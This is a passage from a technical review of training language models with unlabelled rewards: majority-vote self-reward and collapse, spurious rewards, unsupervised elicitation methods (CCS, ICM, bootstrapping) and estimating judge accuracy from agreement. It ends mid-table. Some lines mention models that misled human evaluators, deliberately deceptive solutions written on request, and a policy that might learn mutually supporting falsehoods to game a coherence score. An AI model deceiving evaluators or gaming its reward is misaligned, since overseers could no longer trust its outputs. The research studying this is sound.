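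### Using the collapse as a measurement

Some models collapse much sooner than others. With the majority vote as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout. He et al. propose using this difference to decide which model is worth training with real labels. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match those from an answer key.

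Across seven models from three families, those that took more training steps to collapse gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, it took between 14 and 195 steps. The test used about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for full training runs. According to He and colleagues, it was also more reliable than the usual method, which compares a model's accuracy over many attempts with its accuracy on one.

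They say that the measure needs no ground-truth labels, but their definition compares each reward with the true one, which requires an answer key. A sudden jump in agreement might be used instead, since it coincided with the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' runs. The correlation is also based on only seven models and one test set.

### Random and incorrect rewards

If wrong pseudo-labels can improve a policy, some of the gains from intrinsic rewards may have little to do with agreement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The first version of their paper reported these gains on MATH-500:

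| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Using the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The effect depended heavily on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under such rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent test. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, random rewards had no clear effect on a newer Qwen model.

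A random reward has the same average for every completion, so without clipping the updates would cancel out over many samples. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping in GRPO, which stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by a fifth. For a token at 1%, the limit is 1.2%, but for a token at 90% it is 108%, which the token can never reach. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and the policy shifts towards outputs that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and the model does better when it reasons this way.

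*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, disputes this account. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. Chen and colleagues instead point to the model's initial strength. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training on random rewards does it less harm.

The test may also be contaminated. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark without this contamination.

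Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection after examining seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues and three on confidence rewards. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the models' developers or independent evaluators had measured. In several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. A model may lose points because it puts its answer in the wrong place or runs out of tokens. Almost any training that fixes this will look like progress in reasoning, though a better prompt could fix it without training.

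### Improvement without feedback on correctness

Contamination and formatting probably explain much of the effect, but some of it remains on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained published intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. They first proved that a coin-toss reward gives the model no information about correctness. Changing which answers counted as right would not change the probability of any possible training run.

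Near the start of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The next stage of training used more selective, task-focused data. After a small amount of it, the model started at 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the others gained far less. The effect did not grow steadily during this stage. Across twelve checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

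To test Chen and colleagues' explanation, Mao and colleagues gave the last pretraining checkpoint and the first checkpoint of the next stage the same completions with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of completions and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it cannot explain the difference, and what the model had learned before must also matter.

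In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the instruction probably brought out habits that training could strengthen. They accept that the model may only have become more reliable at writing out answers it could already work out.

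A reward for short answers gives a similar result. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, penalised each completion in proportion to its length and ignored its content. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, while training on correct answers raised it to 62.6%. On AIME 2026, which appeared after all the models in the study were released, accuracy rose from 9.2% to 36.7%, so contamination is not the reason for the gain. But the untrained 8B model scored slightly lower than the untrained 1.7B model, which suggests that it often reached the length limit, a problem that learning to write shorter answers would fix. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed immediately under every unsupervised reward they tried.

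### How much information a reward needs

These experiments show that a reward with no information about correctness can still raise accuracy if the policy already has a useful method that it uses inconsistently. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward is grounded. A fairer test compares the reward with random rewards on the same model, starts from a properly measured baseline, and uses several model families and problems newer than all the models.

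Rahman and colleagues ran something close to such a test across two model families and three subjects. The majority vote produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a time, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Partly correct labels worked far better, as they found in other runs by replacing some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

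So a well-prepared model can improve even when only a minority of the labels are correct. Further training beforehand can also make up for a weak reward. Rahman and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B another 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning. The model then improved with majority-vote rewards, which had failed before. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. The extra text and worked solutions had already taught the model a lot of mathematics, so it had less to learn from the reward.

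Preparation cannot remove every misleading question, and for those that remain, the reward has to include information that the policy's own preferences lack. One source of this information is a task whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as combining given numbers to reach a target.

Many of these experiments also use labels outside the reward, to choose which version of the policy to keep. When Mao and colleagues report the best of 32 random runs, they use an answer key to pick it, and that choice can add as much as five bits of information about what is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that all their unsupervised runs eventually collapsed, so they stopped each one at its highest accuracy on a labelled validation set. Shafayat and colleagues showed that labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to find a good stopping point.

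## Labels chosen because they fit together

Developers can search for labels that fit together across many questions, rather than take a majority vote on each question separately. They usually do this before training, for claims that are either true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is better than response B". They can then fine-tune a model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

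Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation. They assume that pretraining has already taught the model what "correct" or "harmless" means, and that the labels only have to bring this knowledge out.

### A direction that behaves like truth

Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looked for this knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question about whether a claim is true and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It records the activations at the end of each copy, then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" copy, and does the same for "No". Without this step, the clearest difference between the two sets of activations would come from the added word.

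CCS then trains a probe, a simple classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the completed text is true. If the probe gives $p^+$ to the "Yes" version and $p^-$ to the "No" version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, since a claim and its denial cannot both be true. The second term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The formula contains no labels, but swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged.

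Farquhar and colleagues objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that other features follow the same pattern as truth. Suppose the prompt mentions a professor who thinks the jacket costs £84. For any proposed price, the professor would agree with either "Yes" or "No" but not both, so a probe that tracks the professor's opinion can reach the same low loss as one that tracks the right answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that CCS did track a character's opinion in the prompt, and even irrelevant extra words. Which feature the probe finds depends on salience, meaning how readily the model picks out a feature as the one the labels track.

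### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement than logical consistency. (Jiaxin Wen, the first author, also led the study in which trained models misled human evaluators.) Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this mutual predictability is

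$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

To compute one term, the algorithm puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, adds the claim $x_i$, and reads off the probability of $y_i$. The sum is close to zero if the labels follow a rule that the model recognises, and far below zero if they look arbitrary.

Mutual predictability alone has a trivial solution. If every claim has the label "true", each label is easy to guess from the rest. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The score is

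$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

Four claims about which of two things is more harmless illustrate the score. Two compare honesty with lying, in opposite directions, and two compare writing correct code with hacking the tests. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. The table shows three of these four and the trivial solution. The probabilities are invented to show how the score works with $\alpha = 50$.

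| Claims marked true | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and hacking the tests are more harmless | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| Honesty and hacking the tests are more harmless | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| All four | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The mixed labelling scores badly because someone told that honesty is harmless would not expect hacking to be harmless too. The labelling that favours both lying and hacking is just as consistent as the one that favours honesty and correct code. The first of these scores lower only because the model has learned from human text how people use the word "harmless".

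The trivial solution has the highest score in this example. Each contradictory pair counts twice, but a penalty of 4 is small when $\alpha$ is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so their algorithm also removes them directly.

The search begins with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step it picks a claim, preferably one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled claims. If this creates a contradiction, the algorithm tries each consistent way of labelling the two conflicting claims and keeps the best. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and it accepts one that lowers the score by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls to $10/(1+0.99\ln n)$ at step $n$. A change that lowers the score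 by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

Simulated annealing, which accepts some bad changes early on, helps the search escape a poor start. When Wen and colleagues tested the worst case by making all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one dataset dropped only moderately.

### Results against golden and human labels

The main tests used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training, and between 2,048 and 2,560 unlabelled examples for each of the first three tasks below. The table shows the models' accuracy on new examples with each type of label, and that of a CCS probe.

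| Task | Golden or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (golden) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (golden) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
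| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (golden) | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not reported |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within about a point of golden labels. The golden labels for GSM8K depended partly on another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the intermediate steps of each solution. On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels, but each training example had a label from only one person, while the test used the majority view of four, so part of the gain may come from avoiding individual labellers' mistakes. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog task, which Wen and colleagues chose because pretrained models far outperform humans on it.

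The labels' accuracy does not fully explain these results. Wen and colleagues added random errors to golden labels until they were as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels as examples in the prompt did substantially better than models given the altered golden labels. ICM's wrong labels are mostly ones the model would have chosen anyway, so they may do little to obscure the rule behind the right ones. For the same reason, ICM's labels cannot correct the model's misunderstandings.

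Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the pretrained model to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The conversations were too long to fit together in one prompt, so they split the pairs into groups, fine-tuned the model on the labels of all but one group, had it relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for each group. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

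On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, and no people compared them. When the reward models were tested directly, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs beat the one trained on ICM's labels on average. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. However, a reward model trained with only 512 human labels did worse than one trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs.

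### A preference the model cannot guess

To find the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who likes poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and that one was always better by this reader's standard. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

A pretrained model's concept of a good poem has little to do with the sun. ICM can find labels that are coherent under that concept, but nothing in the poems or the instruction indicates what this particular reader prefers. The same would apply to the contract summary from the first section if the customer had an unusual reason to care about the notice period. In both cases, the label depends on a fact found in neither the data nor the pretraining text, so someone has to supply it.

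### How much of the search is needed

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including ICM co-author Fabien Roger, examined ICM in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) by trying simpler methods on the same data. They measured how much of the gap to golden labels each method closed. If a model scores 50% with no examples and 70% with golden-labelled ones, a method that reaches 65% has closed 75% of the gap.

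| Method | Gap closed by examples in the prompt | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Examples with random labels don't show the model which answers are right, but they do show it the format of the task and what kind of judgement to make, which is apparently most of what it lacks. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of the accuracy with golden examples. On GSM8K, accuracy reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with golden ones.

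Bootstrapping closes much of the remaining gap. The model labels some examples, and these labels go into the prompt for each next batch. The consistent version also removes contradictions after each round by keeping the answer the model is most confident in. Bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability, but may raise it indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. It also takes much less compute than ICM, which has to recheck every existing label whenever it considers a new one, so its work grows with the square of the number of labels. Labelling 256 examples with ICM took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four of Nvidia's H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

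The gap between accuracy with no examples and with golden ones may have been partly an artefact of the prompt's format. The original code left a space at the end of the prompt, and Llama models usually treat a word and the space before it as a single token. After a stray space, they tend to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space slightly improved accuracy without examples and helped more when the prompt contained examples with random labels. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with no examples and 78% with golden ones, compared with about 65% and 80% in the original study, so the gap fell from 15 points to 3.

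The match with golden labels also depends on using little training data. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues' majority votes, but the extra data still didn't help.

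They did not run ICM itself on the larger sets, but their explanation would apply to it too. A small training run mostly brings out what the model already knows, and almost any sensible labels can do that. A large run can teach the model something new if the labels contain information it lacks.

### A leak and a difficult replication

The TruthfulQA result has a further problem. The ICM paper describes its consistency rule for this dataset as saying that two different answers cannot both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule it actually used was based on the true labels, and required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their true labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

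They give the example of a question about the largest European city that does not host a national government. The dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers, all false. A model that knows London is a capital can reject that answer, and the rule then forces it to reject the other three, even if it is unsure about Saint Petersburg. The leak probably doesn't account for most of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when they removed the rule. But a method with access to the rule is not fully unsupervised, so a difference of one point from golden labels means little on this dataset.

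Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code, even after confirming the settings with its authors. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers reported similar difficulties to them. Stopping each run at its peak would avoid the drop in accuracy, but finding the peak requires true labels.

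Other evidence is more favourable to ICM. Wen and colleagues suspected that their results were too good, and one of them repeated the work with separate code on a different model, the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other groups have since reported good results with ICM on moral and political questions. One group ran the search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labelling, which requires no true labels and may avoid some of the bad runs.

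### Salient distractions, lopsided data and impossible questions

In the datasets used for these tests, about half the claims were true, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than the one the researchers wanted. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages. ICM required too much compute to run, so they used bootstrapping in its place, alongside CCS and other probes.

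In one experiment, the model saw one right and one wrong solution to each GSM8K problem, along with a distracting remark that a professor favoured one of them. The favoured solution was chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Features that stood out more to the model seem to have reduced accuracy more.

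Telling the model which feature to use did not solve the problem. In a dataset of political statements, the methods could label each statement by whether it was left-wing or by whether it was factually correct. Every method labelled by political leaning when prompted to, and nearly all still did when prompted to label by factual correctness. In a similar test, the methods were prompted to label online comments as sexually explicit or not. Most produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

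Lopsided data matters for tasks such as finding malicious computer commands, where almost every available example is harmless. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because it never used the lopsided data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach reached only 0.67.

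The effect of imbalance is hard to predict. On GSM8K, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong.

For questions with no right answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score right solutions high, wrong ones low, and opinions in the middle. They compared how widely the scores varied:

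$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions and $X$ is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for opinions. The result is 100% if every opinion is scored at the average of the mathematics scores, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%. Some of these methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but gave nearly as confident scores to matters of opinion. A reward model trained on such scores would treat one side of a political argument as correct.

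Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. One trains a probe on the CCS loss for the hard task together with real labels for the easy number-comparison task, in the hope that the easy labels will rule out irrelevant features. The other combines 128 or 256 probes to reduce the influence of any one distracting feature, and weights each probe by whether it agrees with the rest or by how well it does on the easy task. In the test with political statements, only some ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations followed factual correctness. In real use, developers could also miss a failure, since they would turn to these methods when they had no true labels to check against.

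### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why coherence should have anything to do with accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one after another:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}\big)$$

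The order of the answers should not matter, but this is only approximately true of language models. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for something with probability $p$, so $-\chi$ is the length of the shortest description of the answers in a code based on the model's probabilities. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description. Statisticians have long penalised description length to prevent overfitting, on the principle that a simple rule is more likely to hold for new cases.

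The paper illustrates the definition with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it and divide equally among four combinations, at 17.5% each, one of which is mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer, because it takes 1.74 bits to describe and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51.

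ICM optimises something slightly different because it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, with the other four combinations at 24.75% each. Mayonnaise would take 6.6 bits to describe, compared with 2.0 for each of the others, so it would be the least coherent answer. But its mutual predictability would be perfect, because anyone who used it on one food would certainly use it on the other. ICM's score can therefore favour an unusual set of beliefs if they strongly imply one another. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have a similar worry about circular support in reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements.

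The link to accuracy depends on labelled examples. Suppose $N$ randomly chosen questions have true labels. With probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy of a set of answers on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 labelled questions and 99% confidence, the formula gives 20 percentage points for answers that take 400 bits to describe and 63 points for answers that take 4,000. Coherence narrows the range, but the formula gives no guarantee without labelled questions.

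The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which model should supply the probabilities. If there is one right set of answers, and the model needs $B$ bits to describe it, the theorem's guarantee for the chosen answers becomes, leaving out a small correction,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}} - B\sqrt{\frac{2}{NL}}, \qquad L = \log_2(1/\delta)$$

A smaller $B$ gives a better guarantee. More generally, the best model is the one closest to the process that produced the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation, because it has learned from the largest sample.

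The theorem assumes that $L$ is much larger than $B$, so it describes only extremely unlikely worst cases. If $B$ is 400 bits and $L$ is ten times as large, the middle term falls to 10 points only with 800,000 labelled examples. The last term, the only one that depends on the model, is then 1 point. It is always $B/L$ times the middle term, and the theorem assumes that this ratio is small. The theorem therefore supports using a pretrained model but gives little indication of how much it helps. Qiu and colleagues warn that raising a lower bound does not show that a method is best in practice, and they have not compared theirs with other forms of regularisation.

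ICM has no labelled examples of its own. Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, whose training text amounts to a huge collection of prompts and human responses. They conjecture that maximising coherence under such a model roughly balances agreement with that text against simplicity. Coherent labels therefore depend on the facts mainly through human writing that the policy has also learned from, and they do not meet the second part of the definition of grounding.

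One objection to methods that choose labels for their coherence is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most conspiracy theories conflict with the pretraining text and so start with a low score, and that better reasoning exposes hidden inconsistencies. This reply is weaker for mistakes that the pretraining text repeats. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these methods to work when a consistent and salient human belief is wrong.

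The experiments offer some support for the theory. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to difficult mathematics problems, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The deceptive solutions looked more probable when judged separately. The researchers then measured how much the probability of about five related solutions rose when the small model read them together. This increase was larger for the honest solutions, perhaps because a false argument has to avoid facts that the other solutions make likely. However, GPT-5 wrote these deceptions on request, and a policy trained against such a score might learn to write falsehoods that support one another.

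In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, so many runs became less accurate after their best round, which can only be identified with an answer key.

### Moral judgements and group opinions

Moral questions seem well suited to these methods, because people often write about them and reliable labels are hard to collect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), using four pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels matched crowdsourced answers at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on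 those labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones.

Results varied more on a benchmark divided by type of moral reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two outcomes are. ICM may do better when a familiar rule covers many cases than when each case requires weighing its own consequences.

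Alizadeh and colleagues also applied 38 statements about human rights to 213 social groups and counted how often each method failed to affirm a right. The pretrained models failed in 12.0% of cases, their chatbot versions in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. The task favours ICM because ICM labels related statements together. If most groups are labelled as having a right to equal pay, the most predictable label for the next group is the same. This is desirable here, but the same tendency would remove real differences between groups if the question were which rights a country's law protects.

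Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, applied ICM to survey questions that different groups answer differently. For each country or political affiliation, the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B labelled each question with the group's likely answer, choosing answers that predicted one another. A chat version of the model then used these labelled questions as examples to predict the group's answers to new ones. A prediction was correct if it matched the answer most people in the group had given. Feng is also an author of the ICM paper and of Qiu and colleagues' theory.

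| Examples in the prompt | Opinions by country | Opinions by US political affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| ICM labels | 71.7% | 81.9% |
| True survey answers | 71.2% | 81.0% |

Labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but less coherence did about 8 points worse on both surveys. On the survey by country, they were no better than no examples. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' result for random errors. Contradictory answers may fail to convey what sort of group the model should imitate. The effect of model size depended on the task. On the survey by country, only the 70-billion-parameter model fully matched the true answers. But on a test of which reply a certain type of user would prefer, the smaller model in each of three families gained more from ICM's examples than the larger one. The method still needs a fairly capable model, since OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's examples than without them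 on three of the study's four datasets.

The method was also weak for some countries, possibly because the pretraining text contains little about them. Mahbub and colleagues took the three with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each, they supplied true answers to the four questions on which ICM was least certain, held those answers fixed and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. Britain reached 76% rather than 61%, and Indonesia 61% rather than 54%. These figures come from a single random seed, and four answers seem too few to teach a model much about Nigerian opinion. They may instead have moved the search from one coherent set of labels to another that was closer to what Nigerians had said.

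## When agreement between judges can reveal the truth

When several judges answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently, the rates at which they agree can show how accurate each judge is, even without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records, where observers may record different answers to the same question and nobody knows the true one.

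In their model, each observer has a fixed probability of recording each possible answer, given the true one. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the key assumption is that once the true answer is fixed, one observer's response gives no information about another's. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm then estimates the error rates and the true answers together. It can start from the majority's answers and estimate how often each observer disagrees with them. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

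### Three judges and two solutions

Suppose three judges mark statements as true or false, half the statements are true, and each judge correctly marks 80% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the one-coin model, because a single number describes each judge. If the judges' errors are independent, any two of them agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of cases, like the contractors in the section on human labels.

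Someone who sees only the votes can run this calculation backwards. Write a judge's accuracy as $(1+\theta)/2$, so that $\theta$ is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. If judges $i$ and $j$ agree at rate $A_{ij}$, then

$$c_{ij} = 2A_{ij} - 1 = \theta_i\theta_j$$

An agreement rate of 68% gives $c = 0.36$. If the judges are equally accurate, $\theta^2 = 0.36$, so $\theta$ is 0.6 or −0.6 and their accuracy is 80% or 20%.

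Three judges are enough even if their accuracies differ, because the three agreement rates give three equations:

$$\theta_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 58% of the time, and the second and third agree 56% of the time. The values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so $\theta_1^2$ is 0.64 and the first judge is right 90% of the time, assuming that the judges beat chance. The second is right 80% of the time and the third 60%. With only the first two judges, we would know only that the product $\theta_1\theta_2$ is 0.48, which also fits one perfect judge and one who is right 74% of the time. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that the method needs at least three judges whose accuracy differs from chance. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews similar results for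 questions with more than two possible answers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that for yes-or-no questions such estimates approach the true accuracies as the number of questions grows, if errors are independent.

Votes alone, however many we collect, can't show whether judges are right 80% of the time or 20% of the time. If we keep the votes but swap which claims are true and which are false, judges who were right 80% of the time are now right 20% of the time. Choosing between these cases therefore requires information from outside the votes. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers usually make: every judge does at least as well as chance, the judges do so on average, or one named judge does.

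Knowing the share of true statements can also show whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong, unless that share is exactly half. If 70% of the statements are true, judges who are right 80% of the time will answer "true" to 62% of them, and judges who are right 20% of the time will do so for 38%. CCS has the same ambiguity, and ICM resolves it using the pretrained model's knowledge of how people use words such as "harmless".

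It is usually safe to assume that judges beat chance across a whole dataset, but the assumption can fail for part of it. For example, the popular answer was wrong on the misleading questions described in the section on self-agreement.

### When judges share their mistakes

Now suppose each of the three judges is still right 80% of the time, but any two of them agree 90% of the time. The formula gives $c = 0.8$ and $\theta = 0.89$, so the judges appear to be about 95% accurate.

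This could happen if each question has a popular answer that is right 83.5% of the time, and each judge independently gives that answer 94.7% of the time. The method's estimate of the judges' accuracy is then the rate at which they give the popular answer, about 95%. Adding more judges of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but no closer to their true accuracy of 80%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
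|---|---|---|
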